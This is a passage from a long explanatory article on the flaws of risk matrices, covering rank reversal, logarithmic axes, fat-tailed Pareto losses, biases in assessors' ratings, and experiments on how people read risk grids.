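| Red and green | 12% | The right order, guaranteed |
| Red and yellow, or yellow and green | 44% | Usually the right order |
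| Same colour | 43% | Nothing |

All the reversals are in the middle group. Integrating over the overlaps between cells shows that reversals make up only about 1% of all pairs, so when hazards are evenly scattered, the grid's main weakness is that it leaves so many pairs tied. Eight to Late notes that a manager who has to choose between two hazards of the same colour is in effect flipping a coin.

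The guaranteed share is slightly above 10% for this grid and would differ for others. It also depends on how the hazards are distributed. If they are scattered evenly, many are both likely and severe and many are neither, and a grid is best at separating these two groups.

### When a coin does better

Cox's harshest finding is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe hazards tend to be the rarer ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the kind of example he used. Take a 2×2 grid with both axes cut at 0.5. A hazard below 0.5 on both axes is low, one above 0.5 on both is high, and the rest are medium. Now suppose that every hazard obeys

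probability = 0.75 − severity

The risk is then severity × (0.75 − severity), and it depends on severity as follows:

| Severity | Probability | Rating | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Medium | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Low | 0.125 to 0.141 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | Medium | 0 to 0.125 |

Each of these low-rated hazards is a bigger risk than every medium-rated one, so whenever the grid ranks one hazard above another, the order is wrong. If severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, the grid ranks four ninths of the pairs and ties the rest. A manager who followed the grid and tossed a coin for the ties would get 28% of pairs right on average, compared with 50% from tossing a coin for every pair.

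The reversal occurs because the line of hazards passes through the low cell, and the largest risks lie in the middle of that line, where neither probability nor consequence is high. Negative correlation alone does not produce it. Any other number between 0.5 and 1 in place of the formula's 0.75 gives an equally complete reversal, but with 1.25, some hazards reach the high rating and the grid correctly orders every pair with different ratings.

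Vatanpour and colleagues expect likelihood and severity to be negatively correlated in many if not most uses of the matrix, because organisations have already worked to make the worst events rare. Rozell (2015) writes in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* that the least likely events in terrorism assessments often have the largest impact. But neither observation shows that hazards fall along a line that would make the matrix rank them wrongly.

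### Fuel leaks and bioterrorism agents

Rank reversal does not require a special pattern of hazards. Krisper applies the grid from MIL-STD-882C, a US military standard, to one of Cox's examples, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency level, "frequent". The one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated medium. The second is rated high because a ten-pound spill counts as marginal or even critical, although the first leak spills more fuel per week.

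In a week, though, the first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. Range compression on the frequency axis causes the reversal. A leak that happens 840 times a week and one that happens once get the same frequency level, so only the size of a single spill can separate them. An engineer might still defend the ratings if ten pounds at once could poison a stream that steady drips would not. Otherwise, the team could avoid the problem by treating each leak as one hazard and rating the fuel lost per week.

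Rozell takes another example from earlier work by Cox and two co-authors, with three factors instead of two. Analysts score disease agents that terrorists might use from 1 to 6 on accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. They then relabel scores of 1 and 2 as low, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 and 6 as high.

| Agent | Scores | Words | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 6 | Medium, medium, high | 12 | 54 |
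| B | 4, 4, 4 | Medium, medium, medium | 12 | 64 |

Agent A is the greater threat according to the verbal ratings. But the agents are equal if risk depends on the sum of the scores, and B is worse if it depends on the product. (Rozell gives A's product as 36, an error that does not affect the ranking.) The verbal ratings don't show that B is at the top of "medium" on all three factors, while A is at the bottom of "medium" on two.

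The earlier flips came from the choice of numbers for the levels, but here the scores stay the same and the error comes from rounding them. It would disappear if each word stood for exactly one score, but then analysts could give two risks the same label only if they thought the risks were equal. Rozell concludes that even in an emergency, analysts should use a very simple quantitative model or informal expert judgement, which at least does not look more objective than it is.

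### A test on infected blood

Vatanpour and colleagues examined whether the "worse than random" problem appears in real data. They chose infections that patients can catch from transfused blood, because after the HIV and hepatitis C tragedies researchers had worked hard to estimate how common each infection was.

They collected figures for 12 infections in Canada between 1987 and 1996, mostly the share of blood donors who carried each one. The shares ranged from less than one in a million to 90%. They rated severity using the UK National Health Service's five levels, from minimal injury to death, and assigned these values from 10 to 100,000 in tenfold steps. They also used tenfold steps for frequency. Frequency and severity had a strong negative Spearman correlation (which compares rank orders) of −0.81, so the data met the condition that had worried Cox.

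The grid produced no rank reversals. It rated Epstein–Barr virus and cytomegalovirus medium and the other ten infections low, and those two had the largest products of frequency and severity, 90 and 40. The grid therefore ranked 20 of the 66 possible pairs, all correctly, and left 46 tied. Range compression was severe, because the low rating covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

The lack of reversals hardly depends on the severity values, which were judgements. HIV is in the low group, and it would be a larger risk than cytomegalovirus only if one HIV infection were 400,000 times as bad as one cytomegalovirus infection. Vatanpour and colleagues assumed it was 1,000 times as bad.

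The researchers then looked for a reversal. No infection in the data had a frequency between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 100, so they fitted a curve to the real infections and generated four artificial hazards from the edges of its 95% prediction interval. Two of these received a medium rating, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5. TT virus, a real infection with a low rating, had a risk of 3 in the data and 10 on the fitted curve. The grid therefore rated two hazards above one that carried more risk, but this reversal appeared only when artificial hazards were included. The study is good evidence of range compression but weak evidence that matrices do worse than chance in practice.

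Vatanpour and colleagues would keep the matrix as a way to start a discussion, provided that users first consider the likely correlation between frequency and consequence and don't let the ratings determine the decision. They also describe a fix from drinking water safety plans in Alberta, which assign a number to each level of frequency and consequence and use the product to place the hazard in the grid. This probably prevents rankings that are worse than random, but only if the numbers are sound.

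### From a ranked list to a budget

Even if a grid ranked every hazard correctly, a manager who worked down the list until the money ran out could still waste some of it. In *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (2009), Cox compares this approach with choosing the set of measures that does the most good as a whole. The two approaches can lead to different choices when the measures' effects are uncertain and correlated.

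The invented company could face this problem with its medical records, where the expected loss is $2 million a year. It can afford two of three equally expensive measures:

- Filter A stops 60% of attacks.
- Filter B stops 55% of attacks, but it uses the same list of known tricks, so filter A would have stopped all of them too.
- An identity check stops 30% of attacks, whether or not a filter would have caught them.

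A ranked list puts the two filters first and the identity check last. The two filters together stop 60% of attacks and save $1.2 million a year, but filter B adds nothing to filter A. Filter A and the identity check together stop 72% of attacks (60% plus 30% of the remaining 40%) and save $1.44 million a year, so they are the right choice.

Correlation between measures matters even when their savings add up. If two measures depend on the same supplier, they may both fail in the same year, and a cautious company would accept a slightly smaller average saving to avoid that. Cox therefore recommends portfolio optimization, in which an analyst compares whole sets of measures instead of individual measures. This requires estimates of how the measures overlap, which can be hard to get.

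This criticism applies to every priority list. Even a list based on exact expected savings would have chosen the two filters. A risk matrix is less help in choosing measures, because it ranks hazards by size and omits what each measure costs and how much it would achieve.

### Logarithmic axes

The main reply to Cox's geometry is to make both axes logarithmic, like those of the shipping index. Taking logarithms of both sides turns probability × loss = c into

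log(probability) + log(loss) = log(c)

which is a straight line. If both axes use the same scale, every iso-risk line runs diagonally at 45 degrees. It still cuts through cells, because cell borders are still level or upright, but now all the cells on one diagonal cover the same range of risks and can share a rating.

Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, uses a hypothetical example to argue that a grid with logarithmic axes better separates hazards whose risks differ greatly in size. Primatech's *Use of Risk Matrices in Process Safety* lists rank reversal among the method's most significant flaws. Baybutt (2015), also of Primatech, attributes this flaw to linear axes in *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices* and recommends logarithmic ones.

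One of Baybutt's example grids covers accidents that could kill several people. Its four severity levels have upper limits of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, and its seven frequency levels have upper limits ranging from once in 100 million years to once in 100 years. Each cell gives the number of tenfold reductions in risk that a plant must make. An accident that could kill up to 100 people and happens at most once in 10,000 years gets a 3, so the plant must cut the risk by a factor of 1,000. Multiplying the upper limits gives 0.01 expected deaths a year before the reduction and 0.00001 after it, which is also the figure for every cell on the border of "tolerable". Because the grid uses upper limits, its errors mostly lead to too much protection.

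Tenfold levels also limit the errors. Suppose the invented company rebuilds its grid with order-of-magnitude bands, so that each level's upper bound is ten times its lower bound. Likelihood has three levels, starting at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Severity has five, the lowest from $10,000 to $100,000 and the highest from $100 million to $1 billion. The score is the sum of the two level numbers, so a score of k covers expected losses from $10ᵏ⁻¹ to just under $10ᵏ⁺¹.

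| Score | Expected annual loss | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1,000 to under $100,000 | Refunds ($30,000) |
| 5 | $10,000 to under $1 million | |
| 6 | $100,000 to under $10 million | Database ($600,000), records ($2 million) |
| 7 | $1 million to under $100 million | |

The records now tie with the database instead of ranking below it, and they no longer tie with the refunds. The tie with the database is still wrong, but much less so than the earlier ranking.

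Two hazards with the same score can differ in expected loss by almost a factor of a hundred. A 10% chance of losing $1 million and a 99% chance of losing $9.9 million both score 6, but their expected losses are $100,000 and $9.8 million. The grid can also rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one, but the difference is at most about tenfold, because the ranges of neighbouring scores overlap by a factor of ten. For example, a 10% chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $1 million and scores 7, so it ranks above the $9.8 million risk that scores 6. The grid always ranks hazards correctly when their scores differ by two or more, because those ranges do not overlap.

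If each level spans a factor of b instead of ten, risks with equal scores can differ by a factor of almost b², and reversals stay below a factor of b. Halving the width of each level on the logarithmic scale makes b about 3.2. Tied risks then differ by less than a factor of ten, but this requires twice as many levels. Merging scores into a few colours lets tied risks differ by more. If the company coloured scores 5 and 6 yellow, yellow would run from $10,000 to almost $10 million. This is how the blood infections could differ a thousandfold within green although the levels were tenfold. Merging does not make reversals larger, since neighbouring colours still overlap by only a factor of ten.

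Cox's arguments only partly carry over to logarithmic axes, although a reply to a reader on Eight to Late says they would still apply. The ban on red and green cells that share an edge still applies, because its proof requires only that risk rises smoothly along both axes. The ban on red cells in the bottom row need not apply, because it relies on levels that reach down to zero, and the company's lowest likelihood level now stops at 0.1%. The cell for lowest likelihood and highest severity therefore starts at an expected loss of $100,000, while the bottom left cell ends at $1,000. The team can colour the first red and the second green, so a rare catastrophe can get the top rating.

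Levine, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, calls risk matrices "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" for hazards whose likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, even when the axes are logarithmic. The error limits hold only where every level has both a lower and an upper bound. If the company relabels its highest severity level "$100 million or more", a hazard in that level can be a hundred or a thousand times larger than its score implies.

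## What fat-tailed harms do to the top severity level

In the oil-industry grid that JPT describes, the top severity level covers any loss over $20 million, including BP's $50 billion loss from Macondo. The blowout in the drilling example, which has a 5% chance of happening, would therefore be in the same cell whether it cost $21 million or $50 billion. At the $50 million that Thomas and colleagues assumed, it is the largest of the three risks. At $21 million it would be the smallest, with an expected loss of $1.05 million. At $50 billion its expected loss would be $2.5 billion, about a thousand times the other two combined.

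Rank reversals can be just as extreme. On the same scales, a 41% chance of losing $21 million has an expected loss of $8.6 million and gets the top level on both axes, for an ascending score of 36. A 1% chance of losing $50 billion has an expected loss of $500 million but an ascending score of only 6, because it gets the top severity level and the lowest likelihood level.

### One number for the tail

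How much an open level hides depends on how quickly larger losses become rarer. The Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities with many small values and a few enormous ones, describes this with a single number, the exponent:

chance that a loss exceeds x = (minimum loss ÷ x)^exponent

When a loss threshold is raised tenfold, losses above it become 10 times as rare if the exponent is 1, 16 times as rare if it is 1.2, and 1,000 times as rare if it is 3. A low exponent therefore means a fat tail. According to *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), insurers typically use exponents between 1.2 and 2 for pandemics, windstorms and floods, around 1 for earthquakes, and between 2 and 4 for financial risks.

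Suppose a government assesses two hazards, a disease outbreak and a stadium collapse. Each has a 1% chance per year of killing at least 100 people. Deaths follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2 for the outbreak and 3 for the collapse. The formulas in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* give the mean as the minimum times exponent ÷ (exponent − 1), and the median as the minimum times 2^(1/exponent).

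| | Outbreak (exponent 1.2) | Stadium collapse (exponent 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Median deaths, if it happens | 178 | 126 |
| Mean deaths, if it happens | 600 | 150 |
| 99th percentile | 4,600 | 460 |
| Expected deaths per year | 6 | 1.5 |

If the top level is "100 deaths or more", both hazards fall in the same cell, although the outbreak's expected deaths are four times the collapse's. Past cases might not reveal this difference either, because a typical outbreak kills only about 50 more people than a typical collapse.

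Losses from cyber incidents have a tail about as fat as the outbreak's. In the data behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 85% of events cost less than $2 million, but the most expensive 0.5% cost about as much as all the others combined. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.15 produces the same split. One event in 20 cost more than $10 million, the threshold for the invented company's "catastrophic" level, and about one in 30 of those cost more than $1 billion.

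### Which outcome to plot

To place the outbreak on a risk matrix, an assessor has to choose a single death toll. Standards Malaysia's *MS IEC 31010:2021* (2021), the standard on risk assessment techniques, lists this among the matrix's limitations because the ranking depends on the number chosen. Common choices are the most likely outcome, the average and the worst credible outcome. Under a Pareto distribution, the most likely outcome is the minimum, 100 deaths, so the median better represents a typical outbreak.

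The assessor must also choose a probability, either the 1% chance of any outbreak that kills at least 100 people or the chance of one at least as bad as the plotted outcome. The table shows deaths multiplied by each probability.

| Outcome plotted | Deaths | Deaths × 1% | Chance of at least this many deaths | Deaths × that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) | 178 | 1.8 | 0.5% | 0.9 |
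| Average (mean) | 600 | 6 | 0.12% | 0.7 |
| Worst credible (99th percentile) | 4,600 | 46 | 0.01% | 0.5 |

Only multiplying the mean by the 1% gives the right answer, 6 deaths a year. Standards Malaysia notes that assessors generally use the likelihood of the specified consequence. If they read that as the chance of an outcome at least that bad, all three conventions understate the outbreak by a factor of about 7 to 13, because each product leaves out outcomes milder than the plotted point and counts worse ones as equal to it.

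The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a tunnel fire has a 1% chance per year of killing exactly 300 people, or 3 expected deaths a year. An assessor who plots medians at 1% ranks the outbreak below the fire, and one who plots means ranks it above. Wolters Kluwer gives a car crash example in which assessors also treat safeguards differently. One who imagines the worst crash and ignores existing safeguards may record several deaths and call the event likely, while one who rates the average crash with safeguards in place may record one death and call it unlikely.

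The British government deals with this by applying one convention to every national risk. According to an official document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the officials responsible for each risk must specify a "reasonable worst case scenario", so that the best case for some risks isn't compared with the worst case for others. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this scenario as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a new pandemic, the scenario assumes that half the population falls ill.

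This gives planners something definite to prepare for and makes ratings more consistent. But excluding the extremes discards much more of the risk from hazards with fatter tails. An assessor who ignores the worst 1% of outcomes leaves out 46% of the expected deaths from the outbreak, but less than 5% of those from the stadium collapse.

### Rare events that carry a quarter of the loss

The same arithmetic works in any unit. Take a hazard with a minimum loss of 1 and an exponent of 1.2. The share of events with losses above 1,000 is

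1,000^−1.2 ≈ 0.00025, or about 1 in 4,000

and their share of the expected loss is

1,000^−0.2 ≈ 0.25

So one event in 4,000 accounts for a quarter of the expected loss. An organisation that had recorded 400 events would have a 90% chance of never having seen one this large. With an exponent of 3, only one event in a billion would exceed 1,000, and such events would account for a millionth of the expected loss, so the organisation could safely ignore them.

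The lowest likelihood level makes this worse. In the UK government's grid, it covers every probability below 0.2%, measured over two years for malicious acts and five years for everything else, so chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million go in the same row. Merging them does little harm if the rarer outcomes are only slightly worse, which is nearly true of the stadium. In any one year, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a collapse kills more than about 215 people and a 1 in a million chance that it kills more than about 2,150. For the outbreak, the figures are 680 and 215,000, so the number of deaths rises more than 300-fold as the probability falls 1,000-fold.

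Where an open severity level meets an open likelihood level, a single cell can contain hazards with vastly different expected losses. The invented company would rate both a 0.9% chance of losing $10 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million as medium, because both fall in its cell for unlikely and catastrophic hazards. The expected loss is $90 million for the first and $10 for the second.

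Wolters Kluwer warns that rare catastrophes tend to "fall off" a poorly designed grid. The problem is greatest where the likelihood scale records how often something has happened before, because an event that has never occurred gets the lowest score. Standards Malaysia recommends extending the scale down to the likelihood at which the worst consequence becomes tolerable, if there is one. It concedes that a properly calibrated matrix needs very low likelihood levels, which people find hard to grasp.

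### Harm has a ceiling

A Pareto distribution has no maximum, but no outbreak can kill more than the eight billion or so people alive. This ceiling makes little difference at an exponent of 1.2. If every outcome above eight billion deaths counts as eight billion, the outbreak's mean falls from 600 deaths to 587. The mean would fall much further, to about 400, if the outbreak could only reach an island of 10,000 people.

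At an exponent of 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite mean, and the mean with a ceiling depends heavily on where the ceiling is set. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives an estimated exponent of about 0.8, in the convention used here, for 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths relative to population. If the outbreak had that exponent, its mean death toll would be about 2,800 with a ceiling of one million and about 18,600 with a ceiling of eight billion. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, face this problem with some earthquakes. According to *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, they offer only limited cover in such cases, which keeps their expected loss finite.

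The average of past events can underestimate the true mean even when the maximum possible harm is known. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) correct for this by transforming the data to remove the ceiling, analysing the tail with standard statistics for extremes, and reversing the transformation to find the mean. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies this method to deaths in wars above a minimum size. With the lowest minimum, the corrected mean is almost three times the average of the recorded wars. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) takes the world's population as the ceiling for pandemic deaths and also finds fat tails.

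The maximum financial loss depends on whose losses are counted. If the invented company is worth $300 million and a release of patients' records would cost $400 million, the company cannot bear the whole loss. The patients, the insurers and the company's creditors would bear the rest. A register that caps the loss at the company's worth would therefore understate the harm.

### More levels at the top

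Since harm has a maximum, a team can give its top level an upper limit by extending the scale to the worst possible outcome. Standards Malaysia asks for something similar, a scale that extends to the maximum credible consequence. If each level spans a factor of ten, eight levels cover everything from 100 deaths to the death of everyone.

A team that stops earlier leaves part of the expected loss in an open level. The next table shows how much, ignoring the ceiling:

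| Open top level begins at | Outbreak: share of expected deaths in it | Stadium collapse: share of expected deaths in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 deaths | 40% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 deaths | 25% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million deaths | 16% | 0.000001% |

For the stadium, one extra level is enough. For the outbreak, each extra level removes only 37% of what remains.

The UK government gives a new pandemic, a national power outage and, since 2026, the loss of drinking water the same impact level, "catastrophic". More levels could show whether it expects one of these to do ten times as much damage as another.

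But extra levels do not separate the outbreak from the stadium collapse if the assessor plots mean deaths, because the means, 600 and 150, both lie between 100 and 1,000. The 99th percentiles, 4,600 and 460, do fall in different levels. A level with an upper bound can still be too wide to separate the two events. On the scale that experts used to rate 24 AI risks, one level runs from 100 to one million deaths, which covers all four figures.

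Adding severity levels forces assessors to make finer distinctions where they have the least experience. Few people have any basis for deciding whether a hazard would kill 3 million or 30 million. The likelihood scale needs more levels too, or most hazards in the new severity levels will fall in the same row. A matrix with eight severity levels and seven likelihood levels, each spanning a factor of ten, has 56 cells that each need a colour.

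### Automatic priority for the worst level

Wolters Kluwer suggests the simpler remedy of giving the worst severity level the highest priority, whatever the probability. On many grids this changes very little. The invented company would recolour one cell, raising the release of patients' records from medium to high. In the military grid that Krisper reproduces from MIL-STD-882C, every catastrophic hazard is already rated high, except "improbable" ones, which are rated medium.

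But probability then no longer affects the rating of any hazard in that level. If the company cut the chance of a bulk release from 0.5% to 0.0005%, the expected loss would fall from $2 million to $2,000 a year and the rating would still be high. Standards Malaysia notes that if a grid treats the worst level as intolerable at every likelihood, no activity with that consequence can ever become tolerable, however much work goes into preventing it.

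The rule also fills the top rating with hazards that barely matter, because someone can imagine a catastrophic outcome for almost anything. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of one cent, but it would outrank the refunds, which cost $30,000 a year on average. Teams would also have a reason to describe their hazards as just short of the worst level.

Automatic priority makes more sense as a reason to examine a hazard closely than as a final ranking, which fits the Ministry of Defence's view of the matrix as a screening tool. A false alarm then takes a few hours of an analyst's time, while a missed catastrophe could do far more harm. The company would still need another method to decide which hazard within the top rating to spend money on.

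### Several points for one hazard

An assessor can also avoid choosing a single outcome by dividing the hazard into bands and plotting each band separately. For the outbreak and the stadium collapse, this gives:

| Deaths | Outbreak: chance per year | Outbreak: expected deaths per year | Stadium collapse: expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 107 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1.4 | 0.015 |
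| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 0.9 | 0.00015 |
| Over 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1.5 | 0.0000015 |

The table separates risks that the matrix combined in one cell. Almost all of the stadium's risk is in the first band, while nearly two thirds of the outbreak's risk is in the other three.

On a grid, however, readers may take the points for four modest risks. The Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting", where each part appears to carry less risk than the whole, and the matrix offers no way to recombine the parts. Standards Malaysia says that the ratings don't show how many low risks equal a medium one, and that assessors should agree on how to group scenarios before they start. Plotting four points for each of 30 hazards would also put 120 points on a grid valued largely for being easy to read.

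The Ministry of Defence suggests drawing error bars to show uncertainty about a risk's likelihood and severity. A similar bar could show the spread of outcomes, which for the outbreak runs from 178 to 4,600 deaths. That bar would cross from one severity level into another, so the team would still have to decide which colour to give the risk. An analyst who has estimated a probability for every band could use the same figures to draw a loss exceedance curve instead of a grid.

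Those probabilities are hard to estimate. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) used an unusually good record of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. For attacks that killed at least ten people, it estimated an exponent of about 1.4 in the convention used here, give or take 0.1. Two other tail shapes fitted about equally well. The estimated chance of at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 during those four decades ranged from 11% to 35%, depending on the model.

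Small errors in the exponent matter most when the tail is fattest. If the outbreak's exponent were 1.1 instead of 1.3, its mean would be 1,100 deaths instead of about 430, but its median would rise only from 170 to 188. A grid that plots the median can therefore look stable even though the expected loss is very uncertain.

AI risk has no comparable record. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, acknowledges that empirical data are scarce and offers a toy model of how fat tails could arise. In the model, some quantity, such as computing power or the strength of an attack, fluctuates around a threshold. The system causes no loss unless the quantity rises above the threshold, at which point the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be very large.

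The model's tail depends on how losses grow after the jump. If they grow without limit as the quantity approaches the threshold from above, ordinary fluctuations are enough to produce a Pareto tail. If they grow as a power of the distance past the threshold, they have a Pareto tail only when that distance also has one. Perrier discusses both cases but tests neither against data from real AI systems.

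## How people fill in and read risk matrices

The invented company's safety team knew every probability and loss exactly, so the grid itself caused the errors in ranking hazards. People add other errors when they estimate a probability, choose a level for it or read the finished matrix, and better boundaries would not prevent all of these. For example, if one engineer rates the release of patients' records "unlikely" and another rates it "possible", recolouring the cells will not show who is right.

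### What "unlikely" means to different readers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, expresses probabilities in words with fixed meanings. "Very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers understand the words that way.

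In one study, 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the IPCC meant, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit. A control group of 65 saw only the sentences. Another 67 could open the IPCC's table of definitions for its probability terms at any time. The remaining 91 saw a range of probabilities beside each term, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one.

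Among the volunteers who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely" and more than three times the IPCC's limit. The table of definitions helped only a little. For the four main terms, 14% of the ranges given by people with the table fell entirely within the IPCC's ranges, compared with 6% in the control group. Printing numbers beside the words helped more and cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. Even then, the median for "very unlikely" was 17%.

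The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the confusion. Three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" were double negatives, such as one calling it very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. The problem also appears outside the United States. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues studied 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and laypeople again misread the terms as the researchers had predicted.

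Filling in a risk matrix is also harder because the words change meaning from one organisation to the next. "Unlikely" means less than 33% to the IPCC and less than 1% on the invented company's grid. The Illinois volunteers' median for "very unlikely" was 33%, which would count as "likely" on the company's grid. Two managers can therefore agree that a hazard is "unlikely" when one is thinking of 1 in 5 and the other of 1 in 500. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", since each person assumes that everyone else understands the word the same way.

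### Ratings that bunch in the middle

Assessors also seem to avoid the ends of a scale. Smith, Siefert and Drain (2009), in *Risk matrix input data biases*, looked for signs of bias in ratings from industry. Siefert and Smith (2010), in *Cognitive Biases in the Risk Matrix*, give the counts for 1,412 risks from two programmes that used a five-by-five grid:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
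| Likelihood | 58 | 272 | 754 | 288 | 40 |
| Consequence | 20 | 145 | 538 | 599 | 110 |

More than half of the likelihood ratings are at level 3, and only 7% are at level 1 or 5. The most common consequence rating is level 4, and 81% of consequence ratings are at level 3 or 4. This bunching makes range compression worse. Two risks picked at random have a 37% chance of sharing a likelihood level, compared with 20% if assessors had used all five levels equally.

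Siefert and Smith explain the centring with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under uncertainty in which people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. They think dread, novelty and lack of control push consequence ratings up. They also found a weak positive correlation (0.22) between likelihood and consequence ratings, and suggest that engineers rate a risk high at first because they expect to lower it later.

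The counts alone can't establish any of this, because the researchers did not know what the risks were and so could not compare the ratings with true probabilities. The risks may have been of middling likelihood, since engineers have little reason to register something that is almost certain or almost impossible. Siefert and Smith cite an older survey experiment that gives some support to the bias explanation. In it, the answer scale affected how much television people said they watched. On their slides, the same box near the middle stands for 9 to 12 hours a week on one scale and 5 to 6 on the other. If assessors choose boxes in this way, a hazard's rating depends partly on where the company put the boundaries between them.

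### One hazard in several cells

Clearer wording would not remove every disagreement between assessors. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors sometimes gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute the differences to worldviews, beliefs and social influences that assessors seldom acknowledge. They conclude that a matrix in this setting may give an artificial and even untrustworthy picture of which hazards matter most.

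Leisure is probably a hard case for risk matrices, because people disagree about how much danger a playground or climbing wall should have. There is less room for such disagreement about a valve whose failures have been recorded for years. But a hazard with little data and strong opinions on both sides is more like the playground than the valve.

Julian Talbot, who writes on security risk management, is more hopeful. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) predicts that independent teams will reach similar, if not identical, rankings when they work from precise descriptions of the risk and clear definitions of the levels. He offers no data for this, but his advice to name the consequence, the asset, the source of the threat and the event in each entry should remove one source of disagreement. Two people who rate "compromise of sensitive information" differently, for example,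 may have different events in mind, such as espionage by a foreign state and an email sent to the wrong person.

Jensen, Bird and Nichols (2022), in *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, surveyed people with experience in workplace safety to find row and column headings that help assessors tell the levels apart. The Illinois results suggest that headings that include numbers would help more than words alone.

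### The Winton Centre's experiments

People can misread even correctly filled-in matrices, so researchers at the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication ran two randomized experiments on how people read them. The experiments, reported in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), recruited members of the British public online, with quotas for age and sex. They used likelihood levels from the UK's National Risk Register, which are roughly logarithmic, with each level about five times the one below.

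In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats:

- a standard grid with rectangular cells
- a grid with square cells
- a "logarithmic" grid, in which the cells grow towards the top right
- a short paragraph of text

Eight basic questions checked whether participants could read off a risk's likelihood and impact. Another 18 questions required them to compare risks while remembering that the steps between levels were unequal. For example, after reading about a council's flood measures, they had to say which risk's likelihood had fallen by the larger amount. A fall from level 4 to level 3 reduces the probability far more than a fall from level 2 to level 1, although each is a single step.

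Most people could read the grid but struggled to compare risks. Average scores on the basic questions ranged from 6.5 to 6.8 out of 8. On the comparison questions, people averaged 7.75 out of 18 with the logarithmic grid, 7.60 with the standard grid, 7.21 with the text and 7.20 with the square grid. Only those using the logarithmic grid scored significantly higher than those using the text, by about half a question.

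The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, dropped the square grid and added two other changes. Half of the versions numbered the levels 1 to 5, and half labelled them 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The key explaining the levels either stood apart or was part of the axes (or of the paragraph, in the text version). All participants learned from the instructions that each level was five times the one below. These are the average scores out of 18 on the comparison questions, with roughly 100 people behind each:

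| Labels and key | Standard grid | Logarithmic grid | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5, separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1–5, built-in key | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1–625, separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1–625, built-in key | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels made by far the largest difference, raising the average from 7.61 to 10.39. Most of this effect remained when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions that asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which are easier to answer with labels such as 5 and 125. The position of the key had no significant effect overall, and the logarithmic and standard grids did not differ significantly in either experiment.

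Sutherland and Protopopescu's leaflet about the research, *Which risk should I fix?*, reports that people got 11 of the 18 comparisons right with the "geom-log" grid and 7 with an ordinary one. That difference combines three changes. In the table, new labels raise the standard grid's score from 7.60 to 10.32, building in the key raises it to 10.86, and enlarging the cells raises it to 11.05. The larger cells, which give the "log" grid its name, therefore add about a fifth of a question when introduced last.

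The best text version, at 10.91, did almost as well as the best grid and far better than an ordinary grid numbered 1 to 5. But each participant saw only one or two risks at a time, and a grid might help more with thirty risks. In the first experiment, the format made no significant difference to people who had used matrices before, but there were too few of them to rule out an effect.

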